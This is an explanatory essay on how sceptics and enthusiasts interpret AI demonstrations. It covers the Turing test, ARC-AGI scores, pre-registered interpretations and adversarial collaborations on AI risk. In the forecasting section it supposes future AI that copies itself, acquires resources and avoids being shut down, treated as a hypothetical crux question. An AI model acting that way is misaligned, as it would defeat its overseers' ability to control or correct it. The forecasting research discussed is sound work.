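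The researchers also did not ask whether a machine is intelligent, which is the usual argument over AI. A person can decide that love is more essential to being human without denying that a machine is intelligent. The result fits people who accept that AI is capable and look to other qualities for what makes them special.

The experiment may also have come too early to be a full test. In a preliminary survey of 200 people, respondents still rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations. Santoro and Monin note in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such systems every day still feel threatened by AI's advances. Of all these experiments, this one is the most like what happens after a public demonstration,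 when most people learn about the result from an article. But the article in the experiment was about AI in general, and the researchers did not ask what participants believed AI could do.

### Motivated reasoning and backfire

People can make all of the mistakes about AI's accuracy without caring whether AI is any good. *Motivated reasoning*, by contrast, is weighing evidence according to which conclusion one would like to be true. Krašovec explains people's denial of machine intelligence this way, and those who accuse others of moving the goalposts are making the same kind of claim.

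In the best-known experiment on it, in 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Every student read about two made-up studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the penalty deterred murder and the other found the opposite. The researchers swapped the findings for half of the students, so that neither side could favour the study that supported its view simply because the method was better.

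Supporters and opponents both found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it had used. This is called biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

Some of this is defensible, since a study that contradicts something we have good reason to believe is more likely to be flawed, and Jern and colleagues proved that the views of people who reason soundly can move further apart. But it is a mistake to use an opinion to decide which study to trust and then count that study as new support for the opinion. The students also reported how much they thought their views had changed, which is a weaker measure than asking for their views before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 with both measures, people said they had become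 more extreme, but their ratings before and after showed little sign of it.

A similar bias could affect arguments about AI. A sceptic who looks closely at how the researchers graded GPT-4's essays, but repeats a story about a miscounted letter without checking it, is treating evidence as the students did. An enthusiast might check the story about the letter but accept the essay grades without question. None of the AI experiments tested for this bias.

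A stronger claim is that contrary evidence *backfires*, making people more certain of what they already believed. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it had them. Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none reliably backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no backlash. Coppock later collected many such experiments and concluded that people on opposite sides of an issue usually change their views in the same direction, by similar amounts.

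If the same is true of AI, people can still disagree after a demonstration that changes everyone's mind. Suppose a sceptic gives a broad claim a 20% chance of being true and an enthusiast gives it 80%, and both think a win is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. After a win, the sceptic moves to 27% and the enthusiast to 86%. The gap between them has shrunk only from 60 points to 59, so someone listening to them argue would probably think that neither had learned anything.

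*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) also found almost no backfire from AI advice. In the experiment, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then told them whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate. In 98.1% of more than 60,000 cases, people moved towards the advice or stayed where they were. They moved furthest when the advice contradicted an estimate they had been very sure of, and hardly moved when it confirmed one.

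This is evidence against the idea that people resist an AI simply because it contradicts them. It is weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because hardly anyone cares whether a stranger in a photograph is over 21, while a programmer or mathematician who watches a machine do her job has much more to lose. The experiment also tested what people learned from an AI, whereas a demonstration is meant to teach them about one.

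Researchers could test for motivated reasoning about a public contest by adapting Lord, Ross and Lepper's method. They would describe the same contest to everyone, tell half the participants that the machine won and half that it lost, and ask whether the test was fair. Sceptics whose reasoning is motivated should find more fault with the contest when the machine wins, and enthusiasts when it loses. Some of that difference would be reasonable, because a surprising result is evidence about the test as well as the machine. The researchers would therefore have to ask people beforehand how confident they were that the contest was a good test, then check whether their confidence fell more than the result justified.

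## Does it help to say in advance what each result would mean?

Someone who hears a result before deciding what it would mean can interpret it to fit the opinion she already holds, and afterwards nobody can easily tell whether she did. One remedy is to decide first. Many people have named a test in advance. Hofstadter named chess in 1979, and Yudkowsky counts the Riemann hypothesis as a test that people named decades ago. But naming a test commits a person to very little, because it leaves open under what conditions a success would count, how far it would change her mind, and what she would conclude from a failure or a near miss.

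A *pre-registered interpretation* is a dated statement, written before the result, of how each outcome would affect one's beliefs. Nobody wrote one for the Turing test, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles wrote only part of one. In both cases, people later argued about points they could have settled beforehand.

### The Turing test had a number but no agreed meaning

In 1950 Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years, computers would play it so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also forecast that by the end of the century, people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

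The 70% was Turing's forecast, not a pass mark, and he didn't say how much a machine's success should raise anyone's confidence that machines think. He considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he guessed that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred, so his forecast depended heavily on the conditions.

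In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test, at an event the university had organised at the Royal Society in London. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) had taken it for a human, and Reading had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30%. Newspapers around the world reported the pass, and critics attacked it within days. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its clumsy English and its ignorance. Aaronson published a conversation in which it guessed that a camel has three legs. The sample was also too small to show that the true rate was above 30%, since 10 out of 30 is compatible with anything from about 19% to 51%.

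Better experiments followed once language models could hold a conversation. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. They repeated the test under controlled conditions in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and decided which was the person, as Turing had proposed.

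| Test | Machine | Judged human | Real people judged human | Verdict at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Royal Society | Eugene Goostman | 33% | Not in the headline | Pass |
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 66% | Fell short of people |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | Pass |
| 2025, two partners | GPT-4.5, told to act like a human character | 73% | 27% | Pass |

GPT-4 improved only a little between 2023 and 2024, but the verdict changed. If half of the judges' partners had been people, the judges would have been right about 58% of the time in 2023 and 56.5% in 2024. Judges took real people for human more often than GPT-4, by 16 points in the earlier test and 13 in the later one. Jones and Bergen first measured GPT-4 against people, but their later title makes sense only if the standard is roughly 50%, the rate judges would reach by tossing coins. By Turing's standard,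 under which judges are right no more than 70% of the time, all three machines succeeded, including Goostman. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, scored between 22% and 23% in these experiments, missing Turing's standard by only seven or eight points.

The 2024 and 2025 experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers wrote down their plans before collecting data. Preregistration protects against some kinds of selective reporting, but it doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether a machine that passes can think. Jones and Bergen conclude only that the results have implications for debates about what kind of intelligence language models have. In 2023, judges mostly based their decisions on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). A machine could therefore do well without much of what people usually call intelligence, which is a reason to lower the test's likelihood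 ratio.

The 2025 result was by far the strongest of the four, because judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. It "barely made the news", according to Scientific American, whose writer blames attention shifting to general AI, meaning competence across many fields. The result may instead have surprised nobody, because millions of people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years. Both explanations are reasonable, but hardly anyone had written in 2014 how a convincing pass would change their beliefs. We therefore can't tell who had already changed their mind about machine intelligence and who had stopped caring about the test when a machine was about to pass it.

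### What a solution to ARC-AGI was going to mean

Chollet's puzzles came with more guidance on what a result would mean. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes for beating the benchmark. The best score at the time was 34%. ARC Prize (2024) predicted that making language models bigger would not enable them to learn new skills, and said a solution was "on the critical path towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

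The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, then asked Chollet what he would think if the biggest language model reached 80% within a year. Chollet doubted that it would. If it did, he said, he would want to know how, because a company could train a model on millions of similar puzzles, and the model would then rely on memory. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. In a clip from two days later, *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (2024), he is asked whether 80% in a year would mean AGI and answers "quite possibly yes."

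This is about as close as a prominent sceptic has come to saying in advance what a result would mean, and the result came just over six months later. On 20 December 2024, Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Fifteen days earlier, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) had called the test "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world."

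Chollet had not specified whether a spending limit applied to his forecast that no language model would reach 80% in a year, so the forecast was wrong only if the larger run counts. He did change his mind where he had said he would, writing that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He still thought scale alone was not enough, since o3 worked differently from earlier models, apparently by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. That view has held up well. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on the first puzzles in March 2026.

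On the broad claim, Chollet went from "quite possibly yes" to "I don't think o3 is AGI yet." He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and that he and his colleagues had warned dozens of times that year that the puzzles were not an acid test. Two weeks later, in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that passing shows a system has some ability to adapt but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

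His June answers can't settle whether he moved the goalposts, because "quite possibly" could mean 30% or 70% and he had reserved the right to look at the method. Readers who remember the clip will think he backed out, while those who remember the longer interview will think he did what he said he would do. If he had given a probability in June and another in December, readers could have seen how far his view moved.

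Chollet made two new commitments in the December post. He thought o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the puzzles, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in 2025, and it scored about 3%. He also said we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

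Chollet's warning about training on similar puzzles also proved useful. The 2026 paper describes how a company can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened to the first two versions of the test, whether by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test. Sceptics often raise contamination only after a machine succeeds, but Chollet had raised it beforehand, which is a good reason to take it seriously here.

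### One model, two scores

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with short turn-based games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the criterion for beating it in advance. An AI must match human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, on average across all the private games. The score for each level is the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

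The foundation also fixed the test conditions. It did not allow the official score to use a harness, the software that surrounds a model, feeds it information and stores its notes, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of the people who built the harness. It had good evidence for this rule. With a harness that researchers had designed while looking at three of the games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

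The rule soon led to a dispute. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and said that two general settings had tripled the score. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, which the official set-up discarded after each action. The other condensed old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

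By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. Greg Kamradt explains in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The figures below come from that post, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

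| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Even which model is best depends on the set-up, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without it. Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to its predecessor's 7.8% without it. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this mistake. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

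Suppose someone had written in March, "If a machine beats ARC-AGI-3 this year, I will double my estimate that general AI is near." In November she would not know whether that had happened. Under the March rules, GPT-6.2 Astra had not beaten the test, because the official score excludes harnesses. But the adapter contains nothing designed for these games, so the reason for excluding harnesses hardly applies to it.

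A score of 70.3% would not mean that the model had solved seven games in ten, though she might also read it that way and call it a clear failure. The foundation squares the ratio of the human baseline's moves to the machine's, so a machine that finished every level with 19% more moves than the baseline would score about 70%. A machine that played perfectly but never finished the hardest levels could score the same. She would need to have decided beforehand which of these very different results she regarded as close.

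The March paper is also vague about what a win would mean. The foundation wrote that its leaderboard should help the public sense how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, but it also called the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. A contributor to the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would score high on the third version, believers would say AGI was seconds away, cynics would scoff, and Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test and then release a fourth.

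Most of this came true. OpenAI's Greg Brockman claimed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the model's success "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI, and ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4. But ARC Prize didn't accuse OpenAI of gaming the test. Kamradt praised the model's compact symbolic descriptions of each game and reported that it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If an outsider can predict everyone's verdict before the scores arrive, the scores probably don't determine the verdicts.

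In 2024, Chollet's own sign that AGI had not arrived was that we could still invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require systems to create new ideas. Ordinary people may find that hard too, and if they do, the test won't show that we can still invent such tasks.

### How to write one

A pre-registered interpretation can fit on one page, and six steps are enough to produce it.

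1. Fix the conditions. Name the system or type of system, the task, the number of attempts, the permitted tools and who will check the result. If two set-ups are plausible, say which one counts, or treat them separately.
2. List every outcome, including close results, and give the scores that separate them. Add the chance of each.
3. Word the broad claim so that someone could one day decide whether it was true, and write down your present confidence in it.
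4. Write the probability you would give the claim after each outcome.
5. Date the page and publish it somewhere that you can't quietly edit.
6. When the result arrives, report which outcome occurred, what you had promised to believe, and what you now believe. If the two differ, explain why.

Suppose a program is about to play ten games against a champion, with no draws. Ana counts six or more wins for the program as a win, five as a close result and four or fewer as a loss. She gives a 25% chance to the broad claim that within five years a single AI system will be able to do any job people do at a computer. The table shows two sets of beliefs she might register.

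| Outcome | Chance | Belief afterwards, first version | Chance × belief | Belief afterwards, second version | Chance × belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 50% | 35% | 17.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Close result | 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Loss | 30% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 25% | | 30% |

In the first version, the products add up to her starting belief, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Her numbers also imply that she thinks the program would win 70% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 × 35 / 25) and 43% if it is false, and would lose 10% of the time if the claim is true and 37% if it is false.

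In the second version, a win raises her belief and a loss leaves it unchanged. Her beliefs after the match would average 30%, so scheduling a match should by itself raise her confidence from 25% to 30%, which is absurd. She can either lower her figure for a loss or admit that she already believes the claim at 30%, in which case a loss or a close result should lower her confidence to 25%. Averaging also exposes the error of a sceptic who lets only losses count.

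Passing the arithmetic check doesn't show that 35% is the right figure after a win, and someone who writes 25% in every row also passes. But having written that, he can't later cite a loss as evidence that machines are far from general ability.

### What registration has done for science

Nobody has tested whether saying in advance what each result would mean changes how people react to AI, but scientists have two decades of experience with a related practice called preregistration. Researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

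In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a review of large trials, funded by an American government institute, of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other practices changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas or for repeating doubtful studies, which would explain part of the gap.

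Preregistration without a journal's commitment to publish has a weaker record. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues reported in 2024 that 193 preregistered psychology studies had no lower rate of positive results than 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, though the preregistered studies did have larger samples. The rate may be no lower partly because researchers often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues found in 2021 that only two of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* had followed their plans completely. One other study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A team led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre found a similar problem in five leading medical journals, where only nine of 67 trials had reported exactly the outcomes they had registered.

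A dated statement of what each result would mean is unlikely to do much unless somebody compares it with what its author says later. A newspaper or journal could do the equivalent of a registered report by collecting interpretations from a sceptic and an enthusiast before a demonstration and promising to print both alongside the result. Deviations from those interpretations would still be common, but readers could see them.

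### Flawed tests, surprising methods and missing volunteers

Tests often turn out to have faults that nobody anticipated, and an honest observer shouldn't have to keep a promise about a faulty test. After the MIT students found unanswerable questions in the exam on which GPT-4 had a perfect score, it would have been silly to insist that everyone update on that score. Ana can add a clause on permitted revisions. She might write that she will disregard the match if anyone shows that a human chose some of the moves or that the program had seen the champion's private preparation. She should give this a probability too. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the match will be void, and reduces the other chances in proportion, her average is still 25%. The clause must apply to both sides, so that a loss is also void if a technical fault made the program lose two games.

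Success by an unforeseen method is harder to plan for. People who thought chess required general reasoning had not imagined how well a fast search could play, and o3 did not work the way Chollet had recommended. The table can cover some of these cases. Ana could divide her 50% chance of a win into 30% for a system that also performs well on unrelated tasks and 20% for one that can only play this game. She might then write 41.7% for the general system and leave the narrow one at 25%, which gives the same weighted average of 35% as before. When the program wins, she still has to find out which kind it is, but she will already have drawn the distinction.

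A table like this would have helped Marcus in September. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra built symbolic models of the games, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed them. That is a fair reading, since a high score without such models would have counted against him. But a reader who knew only that he had long criticised language models might suspect that he would have felt vindicated by a low score too. He could have prevented that suspicion by writing down before the test what a high score and a low score would each mean.

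No table can cover every method, so people will sometimes revise their interpretations for reasons they didn't foresee. They should publish the old number, the new number and the reason, so that readers can check whether the revisions lean one way over many tests. A careful reasoner can't expect her corrections to favour one side. If each is equally likely to go either way, there is a 1 in 32 chance that five in a row will all reduce the weight given to a machine's success. Someone with that record is probably protecting an opinion, even if each revision sounded sensible.

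The most serious practical objection is that few people will volunteer. Vague critics and vague enthusiasts can never be shown to be wrong, so the people whose commitments would be most useful have the least reason to make them. Even Chollet, who has been unusually willing to say what would impress him, did so mostly in answer to questions. But Patel needed only a few minutes to get him to give a forecast, an exception for memorised puzzles and a description of what would change his mind. Interviewers could also ask for a number. Companies that announce a contest and groups that publish a benchmark could include their own table, since they already write down the scoring rules and know more than anyone about how the test might fail.

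## Does adversarial collaboration bring the two sides closer?

A pre-registered interpretation commits only the person who writes it. A sceptic and an enthusiast can each write one for the same match, define a win differently, and keep arguing afterwards. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design the study together and agree beforehand on what its results will mean.

### Kahneman's rules

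The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for an alternative to the usual exchange, in which one researcher publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply and neither concedes anything. In 2001 he set out rules for it with Ralph Hertwig, his opponent in one such dispute, and Barbara Mellers, their neutral arbiter.

Under these rules, the opponents agree on an experiment whose results could embarrass either of them. Each looks for results that would change their mind at least a little, and says in advance how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes these statements down so that nobody can misremember them. The opponents and the arbiter then sign one article, whatever the outcome. Both sides also accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may propose another experiment, because people who dislike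 a result usually think of something wrong with it.

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about the effect of wording. Many people rate "bank teller and feminist" as a likelier description of a woman than "bank teller", though it cannot be likelier. Hertwig thought people would stop making this error if the questions were clearer and asked about numbers of women. The two ran the experiments together and still interpreted the results differently.

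A later attempt went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. With Mellers's help, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the 2021 data and jointly reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. The 2010 survey had missed this because its questions did not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. The dispute was easy in one respect, because both men were arguing about the shape of one curve and the data that could settle it already existed.

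### Two months of argument about extinction

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a much harder question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in December 2025.

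The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in its wider circle. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the case for worrying and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator present. They had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did itself.

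The median concerned participant gave a catastrophe a 25% chance at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

The gap therefore shrank by about five points, but persuasion probably explains little of that. GPT-4 had come out in March, and three of the six who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had since taken the danger more seriously than they had expected, so the release of a more capable AI system had indirectly reassured them. The project also had no comparison group that went without the discussions, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

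### How to rank a crux

The researchers wanted to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They asked each participant how likely a "yes" was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was yes. The second answer is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event if another happens. From these two numbers and the participant's original estimate of the chance of catastrophe, they calculated how likely the participant must think a catastrophe would be if the answer was no.

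They then ranked the questions by how much each person should expect to learn from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" C:

value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a new belief, q, is from the old one, p, and is zero if they are equal. The formula weights the two possible changes by how likely each is, so a question scores low if a "yes" would transform someone's view but the answer will almost certainly be "no".

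In the report's example, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question's value is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% as much. For comparison, the single best question for the median participant was worth about 5% among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics.

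Sceptics in particular can't expect to move far. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who gives a claim a 0.1% probability can't think there is more than a 10% chance that an answer will raise that probability to 1%.

A second calculation shows whether an answer would bring two people closer together. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers illustrate it with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

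| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR says yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of a catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of a catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would move much more than Blake. They get closer only if METR says no. The researchers combined the two estimates into a 22.2% chance of a yes, which gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. So the best question that 22 people found in two months should close the gap by about one point out of 23. (The report gives 21.48 points, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35%.)

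Even that point comes from a disagreement about the odds. By her numbers, Yael expects her estimate to stay the same on average. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than she does, so by his odds her estimate should fall to about 21% on average.

### Which demonstrations would have moved them

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

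| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of a yes: concerned / sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
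| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since someone who trusts a colleague's judgement can expect the colleague to change it only for a good reason. But it means that the sceptics would learn nothing if alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what its developers intend, changed their minds.

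The researchers asked about a display of general ability in which AI systems write best-selling apps and academic reviews for good journals without human help. The answer had no value to the median person in either group.

The last question in the table is whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Most of these 22 people had in effect answered no in 2023. The sceptics would hardly change their views, and the concerned would if anything be slightly less worried.

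The participants spent only about ten minutes on that question, though, and their quick answers were unreliable. They considered another question, about a series of worsening disasters caused by AI, twice. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if such disasters happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their views very little, but several later became less worried because politicians had started paying attention. People seem bad at predicting what will change their minds, which is a problem for pre-registered interpretations too.

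The sceptics did name one kind of demonstration that would matter to them. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The criteria for such a demonstration need careful wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a confused reader asked what would count, noting that copying a model built for specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic and a worrier who read the same METR report in 2030 could disagree about whether it met the criteria.

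### When the short-term forecasts came due

The sceptics came from a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people debated and forecast long-term dangers between June and October 2022. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

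The tournament also included questions about the next few years. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that then occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Two companies announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

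We don't know whether these surprises changed anyone's long-run view. The scoring compares old forecasts with what happened, so the institute would have to ask the same people about 2100 again to find out. The 2023 project suggests they may not have. Its nine superforecasters had seen a striking new AI system arrive since the tournament, and the sceptics' median still finished at 0.12%. But the institute had picked them for their low estimates, so they may be the hardest people to persuade.

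How far a superforecaster who was ten years out about the olympiad should raise her estimate of extinction depends on how much her doubts rested on slow progress. The median sceptic in 2023 already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. The sceptics mostly doubted that AI would develop a reason to kill everyone, that it could manage to, and that people would fail to stop it. An olympiad result is little evidence on any of these points. However, some sceptics also argued that dangerous AI would arrive after 2100, and faster progress weakens that argument. Those who relied on it should raise their estimates at least slightly.

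### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists can run experiments to test their competing claims, so their disputes are a fairer test of Kahneman's rules than disputes over forecasts about 2100. In April 2025 *Nature* published a joint test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system are bound together, and supporters of the theory expect to find consciousness mainly in the back of the brain.

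Supporters of both theories and a neutral team agreed on the experiment, the theories' conflicting predictions, and how to interpret the possible outcomes, and registered all this in advance. The team then showed 256 people clearly visible images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

Each theory got some predictions right and failed on an important one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the team did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about what people saw than workspace theory implies.

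Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the predictions that had succeeded and suggested that the recordings had covered too little of the brain to detect the synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of workspace theory, stressed the first burst and suggested that people may not pay much conscious attention to an image vanishing. Both suggestions are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described. Either could be correct, but each side raised its assumption only after its prediction had failed. Kahneman wrote his rule about a second experiment for this situation.

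The dispute continued outside the project as well. In September 2023, a few months after the team presented its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

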